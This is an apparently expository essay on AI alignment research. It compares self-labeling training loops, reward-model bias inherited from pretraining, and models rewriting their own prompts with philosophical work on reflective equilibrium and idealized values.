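Biases other than political bias can also grow when a model trains on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on professional biographies and then on biographies it had generated. They report that bias linking gender to occupation grew whether each round restarted or continued from the last model.

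Their detailed results for continued training are more mixed than that summary suggests. The table shows three of their bias measures and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. In one version of the experiment, the model completed biographies whose openings came from human text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples.

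| Measure | Before the loop | Human openings, round 5 | Human examples, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias score | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Gender gap in recognizing occupations | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| MMLU accuracy | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |

Only the version with human openings shows a clear rise in two measures. In the version with human examples, the occupation gap reached 18.8 in the second round and then fell back, while the model lost nearly all its ability on MMLU. Preference for stereotyped sentences barely changed in either version. Bias rose early, but by the last round it is hard to separate from general damage to the model.

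Roe and colleagues may have found different results because their traits were new to the model, whereas occupational stereotypes are common in pretraining text. A loop that pulls a model toward its inductive bias would weaken an unusual planted trait and could strengthen a familiar stereotype. Nobody has tested this explanation by following both kinds of trait in the same loop. Model size alone seems a poor explanation, since Roe and colleagues' document trials included a one-billion-parameter model. However, their measures, training text and sample sizes also differed from those in the bias studies.

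### Starting data against starting model

Researchers can separate the influence of the starting model from that of the data by training several models on the same dataset and the same model on several datasets. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and two datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset was meant to teach particular values.

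Bhatia and colleagues asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. On immigration, training a Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

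The datasets show the same difference, with 72% of the relevant items in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. The contrast appeared in both model families, so in this experiment the starting data largely determined the stance. But the measure has only three categories, and much of the difference is in whether a model takes a side. Two models that are both neutral on immigration might still have different values.

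The researchers then applied preference training, using two popular datasets and three algorithms, and concluded that it caused "minimal to no" change in values. But some changes were larger than that. One algorithm, SimPO, raised support for the climate topic by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, a bigger increase on immigration than Alpaca had produced. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mainly in style and length, so the training gave little consistent direction on values.

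To provide a clear direction, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive answers were the preferred ones, and in the other the opposing answers were. The algorithms responded very differently on immigration:

- PPO, which penalizes distance from the starting model, left the stance almost unchanged in both versions.
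- DPO raised support by 0.53 when support was the preferred side. When opposition was preferred, it moved the model only partway, because opposition had been rare at the start.
- SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised support by 0.15 when support was preferred.

The DPO result directly suggests that the outcome depends on where the model starts, since two opposite sets of preferences produced unequal changes in the same model. It is unknown whether the difference would have disappeared with more training.

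An informal report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar pattern in Gemini, where most safety-related properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend the finding to other model families or show how much pretraining contributes on its own.

### What the base model leaves in a judge

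*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows the base model's contribution more clearly. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score answers, usually on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Its scores often guide later training.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" Across 54 versions of such questions, Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data. The Llama-based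 model gave its highest score to "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to "Love".

The difference existed before reward training. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed it in the probabilities they gave to the same words, so it isn't merely a product of instruction training. Among the instruction-trained versions, it generally grew with model size.

To measure how long this inheritance lasts, the researchers trained reward models on both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over about the first third of training, then stabilized without closing. In runs that used from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the final gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it.

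That number isn't a general threshold. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both Llama and Gemma reward models after 100,000 pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another team still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method deliberately preserves part of the original language model, which may also preserve its preferences.

Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest why so much data is necessary. If most pairs differ in style, few of them bear on whether freedom matters more than love, so the base model's preference survives. The two studies are therefore compatible, because starting data can greatly change the stances they address while differences between base models remain in values the data rarely touch.

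The difference that remains between Christian and colleagues' two reward models could matter more in a self-labeling loop than it does after a single pass. The two models moved closer because the same outside preferences corrected both. If each model produced its own later labels, nothing outside the loop would keep correcting it. When a fixed judge selects answers over many rounds, even a small difference in its scores can determine which answers are kept, so a judge built on Llama and one built on Gemma might lead the same model to different endpoints.

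### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied a loop with no seed values. Six models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, each began with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). In each round, the model drafted new instructions, tested them in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds.

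There were 54 runs, nine for each model. In a third of them the model had no assigned goal, in another third its task was to make itself happier, and in the rest its task was to make itself better by its own definition.

Stroganov compared the final prompts by checking which of 14 value themes, such as honesty, care and playfulness, each one mentioned. The overlap between two prompts is the number of themes they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.587 for two prompts by the same model and 0.476 for prompts by different models. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels thousands of times, the average overlap between prompts with the same label was 0.493, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

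The effect is real but modest. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, at 0.77. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.28, lower than the overlap between different models. This was partly because it sometimes shortened its prompt until few themes were left; one final version was eight words long.

A separate analysis looked for values that the prompts endorsed, excluding rules that they only stated. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. They were usually present in the first prompt, so they didn't emerge gradually through the loop. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any loop, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. The margins were small, from 0.03 to 0.17, but they all suggest that the final prompts reflect values the model already had.

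The runs also show several ways in which a loop can settle or fail to settle:

- Both Claude models declared themselves finished in all of their runs, often after one to three rounds.
- GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov let one of its other runs continue for 101 rounds, and it was still replacing about 30% of its distinct words each time.
- Gemini 3 Pro, when asked to make itself happier, moved among a few invented characters, including a weaver, a gardener and a prism. In one run they returned every four or five rounds in a loose cycle.

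A model's behavior can stay stable while its instructions keep changing. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's revisions and had the model answer the same question under the old and new instructions. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better, without knowing which was which. Its verdict changed in every case when the order of the answers was swapped, so it showed no reliable preference for either version. The quality of the answers may have been close to a fixed point even though the prompt was far from one.

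These results concern words in prompts. The models' weights never changed, and apart from a small set of comparisons like those for GPT-4o, Stroganov didn't test what the models did. A model can mention honesty in its instructions without becoming more honest. Companies may also add hidden instructions, so differences between models may not come from pretraining. The finishing rates are also rough, because each combination of model and task had only three runs.

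### Which designs separate the two influences

A study can separate the effect of the seed from that of the base model only if it varies each while holding the other fixed. It must also run for many rounds to provide any evidence about fixed points.

| Study | Starting data | Starting model | Rounds of self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Seven traits, in varying amounts | Several | Up to 20 or more |
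| Guo and colleagues | Two collections of text | Two | 10 or more |
| Proskurina and colleagues | One collection | One | 5 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Two datasets | Four | None |
| Christian and colleagues | Two sources, in varying amounts | Two, later three | None |
| Stroganov | Always an empty prompt | Six | None (up to 101 prompt revisions) |

The studies by Bhatia and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues separate the two influences most cleanly, but neither team trained a model on its own output. Their results describe the state in which a loop would begin, but can't show whether the loop would then widen, preserve or erase the remaining differences.

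Roe and colleagues come closest to a full test because they followed planted traits for many cycles and compared them with the initial model's own scores. A planted trait has lasted so far if its score stays level, and has faded if its score falls back to the initial model's. But they scored each trait on its own scale and didn't plant opposites, such as contempt for humanity and affection for it, to see whether the two runs would converge. They also chose the number of seed examples separately for each model and trait, which makes it easier to start models at similar trait strengths but harder to tell how the same seed data would affect different models.

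Stroganov's design varies only the model, so the resemblance among a model's final prompts can't show that a different starting prompt would have led to similar ones. A simple extension would start each model from another model's final prompt. If GPT-5.1 started from Claude's eight-word final prompt and still returned to its usual themes, that would be evidence that the model has its own basin of attraction, at least for what it writes about itself.

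## Reflective equilibrium and its dependence on starting commitments

People also revise their values by checking them against one another. To reach reflective equilibrium, they adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two support each other. This process is the closest human counterpart to a self-labeling loop. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much the result depends on a person's starting commitments, and recent computer simulations provide some quantitative evidence.

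### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s for rules of logic, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, *Reflective equilibrium*, 2025). Goodman held that we amend a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Rawls applied this to morality, starting from considered judgments, the verdicts a person reaches confidently and calmly.

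Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the method with a person who starts with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five workers.

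The person then considers the principle that one should let five people die if saving them requires killing one. It explains why framing and pushing are wrong, but it implies that diverting the trolley is wrong too. The person could reject the principle, narrow it, or change their mind about diverting the trolley. Each option restores the fit, so fit alone doesn't determine which to choose.

In "wide" reflective equilibrium, judgments and principles must also fit background theories, such as what psychology has found about when moral intuitions mislead us.

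### Temporary fit and final result

Writers use "reflective equilibrium" in two senses. Philosophers usually mean a temporary fit that the next hard case may upset. Some writers on AI mean the final view a person would hold after considering every relevant case and argument. Rawls sometimes came close to this second sense. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, quote a 1975 passage in which he describes a view that would survive rational comparison with every feasible alternative.

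A temporary equilibrium is a fixed point for the cases considered so far. A new case changes the map, so the old fixed point may no longer be one. The final result would be the limit of this process as cases and arguments run out. This limit may not exist, since a person might keep moving among the same few views as they revisit old arguments. If it does exist, it might depend on the order in which the arguments came up. Accounts of idealized values need this limit, but the simulations described here study temporary equilibria.

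### A score for how well a view fits together

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can run. A topic is a list of N sentences and their negations, together with arguments that fix which sentences imply which. The agent has a set of commitments, the sentences it accepts, and a theory, a consistent set of principles from the same list. Each combination of commitments and theory has a score:

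Z = αA · account + αS · systematicity + αF · faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Each measure equals 1 minus the square of a penalty:

- Account is how well the theory's implications match the commitments. The penalty is 1/N for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3/N for each implication on which the agent has no view.
- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
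- Faithfulness is how much of the starting point the agent keeps. The penalty is 1/N for each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments carry no penalty.

The agent picks the theory that scores best given its current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes. In every round, faithfulness is measured against the initial commitments.

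In the trolley example there are four sentences, the three judgments and the principle. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. The model's formulas then give these scores for three possible first theories:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never kill one to save five | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| All three judgments, each as a principle | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
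| Only "the bystander may divert the trolley" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The agent adopts the principle against killing, and in the next step it accepts everything the principle implies, including that diverting the trolley is wrong. Reversing its earlier judgment about the trolley lowers faithfulness to 0.94, but this reduces the total score by only 0.006. The total still rises to 0.99 and nothing changes after that, which is the end state Freivogel reports.

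Different weights can preserve the judgment about diverting the trolley. With 0.70 on account, 0.20 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness, the same agent treats its three judgments as three principles and stops at a score of 0.95. The single principle with all its implications would score higher, at 0.99, but the agent never reaches it because each step changes either its theory or its commitments, and no single step improves the score.

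Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends at a fixed point. The agent changes its view only when this raises the score, so it never returns to an earlier state, and a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many states. In 500 simulations with random initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score. When the weights varied at random instead, 88% did.

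One initial commitment can decide the endpoint when two principles are evenly matched. In one example, two principles each account for three of the agent's five initial commitments, and the agent adopts one of them at random. If the agent instead starts with the opposite view on one sentence the principles disagree about, it always adopts the principle that agrees with that view. It also gives up another initial commitment that this principle doesn't explain.

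The initial commitments matter even if faithfulness has no weight, because they determine which theory the agent picks first. Without faithfulness, any single principle scores perfectly when the agent accepts exactly what it implies, so every such state is a fixed point, and the initial commitments determine which basin of attraction the agent starts in. When faithfulness has some weight, they are also part of the map, as seed labels are when designers keep them in the training set.

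### How many starting points lead to the same view

Freivogel used this model to test whether reflection makes people's views converge. The main experiment used 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and two random sets of initial commitments. Freivogel counted only full equilibria, which have the best possible score and a theory that implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else.

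Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, and for the rest the outcome depended on how the agent broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had a single possible endpoint, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) they ended with the same view.

Agreement short of identical commitments also increased. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Some of this increase comes from agents removing their own contradictions, because an inconsistent set counts as incompatible with every other set. A finer, sentence-by-sentence measure of similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, reflection made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In those cases, any theory that covered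 both agents' commitments was too unsystematic, so each agent chose a more systematic theory that conflicted with the other's.

A second experiment covered all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments for each of 30 topics. In one topic, 1,143 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different endpoints, and half of these were each reached from 23 or fewer starting sets. The median number of endpoints across topics was also 22. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but in every topic each sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another.

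Freivogel repeated the experiments with other weights, which shows what produces the convergence.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Median endpoints per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 55 |

Agents agreed most when systematicity had the most weight and least when faithfulness did. Freivogel suspects that systematicity explains most of the increase in agreement, and says that critics of reflective equilibrium tend to overlook it. But the simulated agents all measured systematicity in the same way. People who disagree about what makes a moral theory simple or powerful would lack this common influence. Real moral topics also involve far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties.

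### Same starting point, different results

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) studies people who encounter cases one at a time. Suppose you believe that we should maximize average well-being, and someone argues that eugenics would do so, but practicing eugenics seems clearly wrong to you. You could set the intuition aside, postpone the case, change the principle, or keep it but apply it less broadly. Two people with the same principle and intuition can choose differently and both be using the method correctly.

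In their model, a case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which other cases may differ from the central case. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

For example, suppose a principle excuses any lie that differs from a central case on at most one of four features: whether it protects someone, is trivial, harms nobody, and is later confessed. The central case has the first three features but not the fourth. The agent then meets a trivial, harmless lie that protects nobody and is later confessed. It seems excusable, though it differs from the central case on two features. The agent can accommodate it by changing the central case to a lie that protects nobody, or to one that is later confessed. If the agent then meets a trivial lie that harms someone, protects nobody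 and stays secret, it will excuse that lie if it made the first change and condemn it if it made the second.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents who never communicated. When the agents started from different principles, the groups ended with close to ten different equilibria. When they started from the same principle, they still drifted apart, and did so more when more cases came with intuitions. An agent must choose whenever an intuition clashes with its principle, and its later choices build on earlier ones.

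The agents often, but not always, converged on a single principle when they shared almost everything: the starting principle, the order of cases, the number of intuitions, the ranking of features by importance and the usual way of resolving conflicts. Intuitions that consistently followed one key feature helped the agents converge only when at most about a tenth of the cases had intuitions.

The agents probably diverge more than they otherwise would because they never reconsider a case after accepting or rejecting it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this simplification because it guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium, and they argue that real people, who lack such advantages, should find agreement no easier. But the rule also makes early accidents permanent. Real people can reverse an early verdict, so they might agree more often than these agents did.

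Brun and colleagues also describe a later version of the model in which agents announce their verdicts and treat each other's as precedents. Groups with more connections were more likely to converge on the same principle. The principle they converge on may still depend on who judged a case first.

### Objections about the starting point

In 2010, the philosophers Kelly and McGrath objected that people with different starting points could follow the method perfectly and still reach very different views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter report that Kelly and McGrath concluded that a person should start from the judgments they are justified in holding, which aren't always the ones they make calmly and confidently. The method then depends on a justification that comes from outside it.

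A related objection is that bad starting commitments can lead to a bad equilibrium. Stich and Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people could reach equilibrium while committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Richard Brandt complained that the method just reshuffles a person's initial prejudices.

In the formal model, a bad starting commitment can lead to a perfect score. Suppose an agent's only initial commitment is that the judge may frame an innocent person. The agent can adopt this as its theory and accept the theory's one implication, that the principle against killing one to save five is false. The result scores perfectly, whatever the weights. An agent with more initial commitments would be more likely to face a conflict, but the score measures only fit, so a high score doesn't show that the starting point was good.

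Beisbart and Brun reply that wide reflective equilibrium can also use background theories to correct commitments. For example, a person who accepts probability theory has a reason to give up the gambler's fallacy, and theories about memory or intuition can show that some judgments come from an unreliable source. They also concede that coherence can't create credibility out of nothing, so some commitments in the final state must be credible independently of how well they fit the rest. They think we shouldn't expect any method of justification to turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones.

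These replies only move the problem to an earlier step. For a value learner, they imply that either someone must judge which seed labels are credible before the loop starts, or the base model must already be able to detect the bad ones.

Another proposal is to start only from judgments that equally competent people share. Folke Tersman argues that when such people dispute a verdict, nobody should count it among their considered judgments. Brun and colleagues point out, and Tersman acknowledges, that with fewer judgments to start from, more theories fit equally well. Designers who removed every disputed label from the seed data would face the same trade-off, and the base model's inductive bias would determine more of the answers.

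Freivogel also defends a pluralist view on which several incompatible equilibria can be justified, as do Beisbart and Brun. Justification doesn't guarantee truth, and people with different evidence can reasonably hold different beliefs. Beisbart and Brun compare this to physics, where rival accounts of quantum measurement each do better by some standards and worse by others. Pluralism explains how two people with different starting points can reach different views and both be reasonable. But the result still depends on the starting point, so pluralism gives designers no way to choose between two sets of seed labels that would each lead to a coherent view.

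### Language models trained on their own inferences

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, built a self-labeling loop inspired by reflective equilibrium. They trained 120 small language models from scratch, each on about 100,000 texts by a different group of simulated authors. The texts were in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". Each author had a consistent ranking, but the rankings differed between authors.

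A model that learns how popular each sentence is can become inconsistent even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors rank Ann, Bea and Cleo from tallest to shortest. The first ranks them Ann, Bea, Cleo, the second Bea, Cleo, Ann, and the third Cleo, Ann, Bea. Two of the three say that Ann is taller than Bea, two say that Bea is taller than Cleo, and two say that Cleo is taller than Ann. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. In Betz and Richardson's tests, the trained models' beliefs roughly followed the authors' votes, and the least consistent models violated about one in five of the constraints tested.

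Each model then went through 600 rounds of self-training. In each round, it received sentences in which it had high confidence as prompts and generated continuations. A program kept the continuations the model scored highest, hid their relation words, and trained the model to fill them in.

Inconsistency fell substantially, and in one set of models, trained on texts by 15 authors with very different views, the share of violated constraints fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts produced no comparable improvement. A model could avoid contradictions by becoming unsure of everything, since assigning a probability of 50% to every sentence violates no constraint. In most models, confidence dropped sharply at first but then rose while inconsistency continued to fall.

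Betz and Richardson attribute the improvement to how the models write. A model trained on texts that contain arguments tends to continue with sentences that follow from what it has already written. It would otherwise give some of these sentences a low probability. Training on them raises that probability, so the model comes to believe more of what its beliefs imply.

The models' beliefs also settled. Changes became smaller from round to round, and the distance from the starting beliefs leveled off. Models that started out more coherent changed less. A model with few conflicts among its beliefs has little to repair, so this kind of loop would probably leave a coherent but mistaken set of values mostly unchanged.

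The experiment doesn't show that different starting points lead to the same endpoint. There are about 10³⁷⁵ ways to rank 200 people, all of them consistent. Betz and Richardson measured convergence by comparing each model with its own earlier states, so we can't tell whether two models ended with the same ranking. They also gave the simulated authors no correct ranking to discover.

The artificial language also limits the comparison with moral reflection. It can express only comparisons between two individuals, so the models couldn't use it to state general rules, such as the rule that anyone taller than Bea is also taller than everyone shorter than Bea. They could make their judgments fit together, but they had no principles to revise.

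### Comparing reflection with a self-labeling loop

A person's initial commitments correspond to the base model and the seed labels together. Those commitments include everything the person already believes about the topic, and the base model already has many inclinations before the few seed labels are added. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) separates the two similarly, comparing pretraining text to raw moral intuitions and human preference data to considered judgments. Freivogel's simulations vary the whole starting point at once, so they show that it matters but not how much of its influence would come from the seed labels.

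Systematicity works like inductive bias, since both favor some conclusions over others that fit the judgments equally well. Freivogel's agents agree more when they give systematicity more weight, and chains of Bayesian learners converge when every learner has the same prior. But a person can state and defend a preference for simple principles, while a network's bias is implicit in its architecture and pretraining.

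Faithfulness corresponds to keeping the seed labels in every round, because in both cases the starting point never loses its influence. For example, endless self-distillation with retained labels gives the same result as one fit with penalty λ/α. However, regression shrinks every pattern in the labels by some amount, while Beisbart and colleagues' agent either keeps a commitment or gives it up. A KL penalty toward the base model is a looser match, since it preserves the base model's behavior rather than the seed labels.

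Account, the fit between theory and commitments, has a weaker counterpart. Methods that choose labels for mutual coherence measure how well judgments fit with each other. They use the base model in place of an explicit theory. Constitutional AI has explicit principles, but training adjusts the model's answers to fit the constitution and does not revise the constitution.

### Alignment training as wide reflective equilibrium

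Brophy sees this one-way adjustment as the main gap between constitutional AI and reflective equilibrium. Brophy proposes treating alignment training as wide reflective equilibrium and revising the principles whenever they conflict with firm judgments about cases. A program would look for contradictions between a model's answers and its constitution, and people would review the constitution if conflicts persisted. Anthropic has since moved a little in this direction by getting comments from earlier Claude models on drafts of its constitution.

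Brophy also argues that a process of this kind would help justify the resulting values, whereas current tests mainly measure whether a model's outputs match human opinion. The argument is conceptual, and no experiment tests it. The mapping is also loose. Brophy counts drafts of a constitution among the considered judgments, its principles among the moral principles, and the constitution as a whole among the background theories. But background theories are supposed to have independent support so that they can correct the other two, and a constitution isn't independent of its own drafts and principles.

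Two-way revision could also make the endpoint depend more on the starting model. In the linear model of a self-judging loop, a constitution that the judge always reads the same way eventually outweighs the model's original habits. If the model's answers can change the constitution, those habits can influence the standard meant to correct them. The endpoint would then depend heavily on the people who review the changes.

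### Reasons, standards and new cases

A person who changes a judgment through reflection has reasons for the change. Someone who stops approving of diverting the trolley can explain that it involves killing one person to save five, and someone else can challenge that explanation. By contrast, a training loop changes a verdict because the change lowers a loss. Betz and Richardson's models come closest to having reasons, since they change their beliefs by writing out what follows from them. For large language models, Brophy concludes that the designers do the reflecting, and that any equilibrium in the model only simulates reflective equilibrium.

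People can also revise the standards by which they reflect. A person might decide that simplicity matters less in ethics than in physics, or that disgust is a poor guide to right and wrong. Beisbart and Brun mention Catherine Elgin's theory of reflective equilibrium, in which a person has to justify these standards too. In Beisbart and colleagues' model the weights are fixed, as the loss function is in most training loops. If an agent could change the weights, the proof that reflection always ends would no longer hold, because a position the agent had abandoned might score better under the new weights and the agent could return to it.

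Self-labeling and reflective equilibrium differ similarly in how they handle new cases. A self-labeling loop can receive new prompts in every round, but its current state determines the labels. When people meet a new case, their reaction can contradict what their principles led them to expect, as in the example of eugenics and average well-being. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, intuitions come with the cases and don't depend on the agent's current principle, so they act more like labels from an outside judge than like pseudo-labels. Intuitions that conflicted with an agent's principle also made the agents diverge, because each conflict forced another choice about what to revise.

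## Idealized values and the claim of a broad basin of attraction

Reflective equilibrium gives a person a coherent set of values, but someone who started with different values might have ended with a different set. Some philosophers hold that a person's true values are those they would have after reflecting under ideal conditions, so people can be wrong about their own values. This view works best if reflection leads to a definite set of values. Some AI safety researchers similarly hope that a system that starts with roughly the right values, or that accepts correction, will move toward better values over time.

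### Ideal advisors

Suppose you want to drink a glass of petrol because you think it is gin. According to ideal-advisor theories, drinking it is bad for you because a better-informed version of you would advise against it. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives one of the best-known versions. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarizes it as the view that something is good for you if a fully rational and fully informed version of you would want the actual you to desire it. The advisor's wishes are about your situation rather than its own, so a fully informed version of you would want you to carry a map even though it would have no use for one itself.

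David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. Michael Smith (1994) defended a related account, in which you have a reason to do whatever your fully rational self would want you to do in your circumstances. He also claimed that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances.

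The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks whether something is good for me because my ideal self would choose it, or whether my ideal self would choose it because it is good for me. These theories and their rivals give different answers. If the choice makes it good, then when two ideal selves disagree, there is no fact about which of them is right. If the ideal self only detects what is good, at least one of them is mistaken.

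### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole and proposes it as a guide to what a very powerful AI should do. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. For harder questions, the AI would have to extrapolate much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company.

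Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how much trust an extrapolation deserves. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

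The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that may not justify filling people's lives with it, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would ask a programmer or shut down.

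Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky drops the rules about agreement from the starting procedure, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove by compromise. The starting procedure would instead work out which procedure people would want to replace it. The proposal then becomes a loop whose state is a definition of volition. Yudkowsky notes that different starting definitions may fall into "different self-consistent attractors", or may all lead to essentially the same endpoint.

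The four accounts need different kinds of convergence.

| Account | Whose reflection must agree | If it doesn't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | All fully informed versions of one person | Nothing definite is good for that person on the disputed matter |
| Lewis | The people we count as "we" | Different groups have different values |
| Smith | All fully rational people | People lack the kind of reasons they think they have |
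| Yudkowsky | Much of humanity, weighted by how strong and clear their wishes are | The AI leaves the matter open or shuts down |

### Why full information may not give one answer

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that full information may not produce a single advisor even for one person. To advise you on whether to enter a monastery or become a trader, your ideal self would have to know what living each life is like. Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all this knowledge at once, because part of what a sheltered life is like is not knowing the alternatives, and a fully informed advisor knows them. If the advisor instead lived each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recovered all the memories at the end, the order of the lives could affect which one the advisor prefers.

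Rosati pointed out that an advisor also needs a character with which to respond to the information. A timid person and a bold one could know the same facts about mountaineering and want different things. If your ideal self keeps your timidity, it may fail to appreciate climbing, but without that timidity it is less clear why its wishes should have authority over you.

Carlsmith (2021) makes both points in *On the limits of idealized values*. People's values often depend on whom they met or what they read first, and this may still be true of idealized people who eventually read everything. Simulated agents that start from one principle can diverge in the same way. A mind with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that compute something no human can understand.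 This being warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It isn't obvious that Carlsmith should believe this being, even though it began as him.

### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith's main argument is that someone has to choose the idealizing procedure, and that this choice already expresses values. People have conflicting desires, not a fixed goal that a procedure could hold constant while adding knowledge. On the view in question, their true values are whatever the procedure produces from those desires, so nobody can check the procedure against an independent right answer.

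Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might regard it as brainwashing before reading it but would regard it as insight afterwards. What the person "truly" values therefore depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and the facts about the novel don't settle whether it does.

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify a procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes. Full information is the strongest candidate, but facts alone don't determine how to weigh a principle against an intuition, or one desire against another. A second is to choose the procedure using the person's present attitudes. But those attitudes may conflict, and if they alone decide which procedure is right, the person can't be wrong about how to reflect.

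The remaining option is to use the procedure that the idealized person would choose. This is circular, and many procedures would pass. If someone brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you might well look back on the brainwashing as the moment you realized what matters. A procedure endorsed by its own output is at a fixed point, but such fixed points are easy to find, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the procedure is good. The same is true when a language model approves of the training that produced its values.

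Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of you reflected for a thousand years, you could still ask whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake. Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are at best advisors, and that people have to decide for themselves which ones to trust.

### Living with several endpoints

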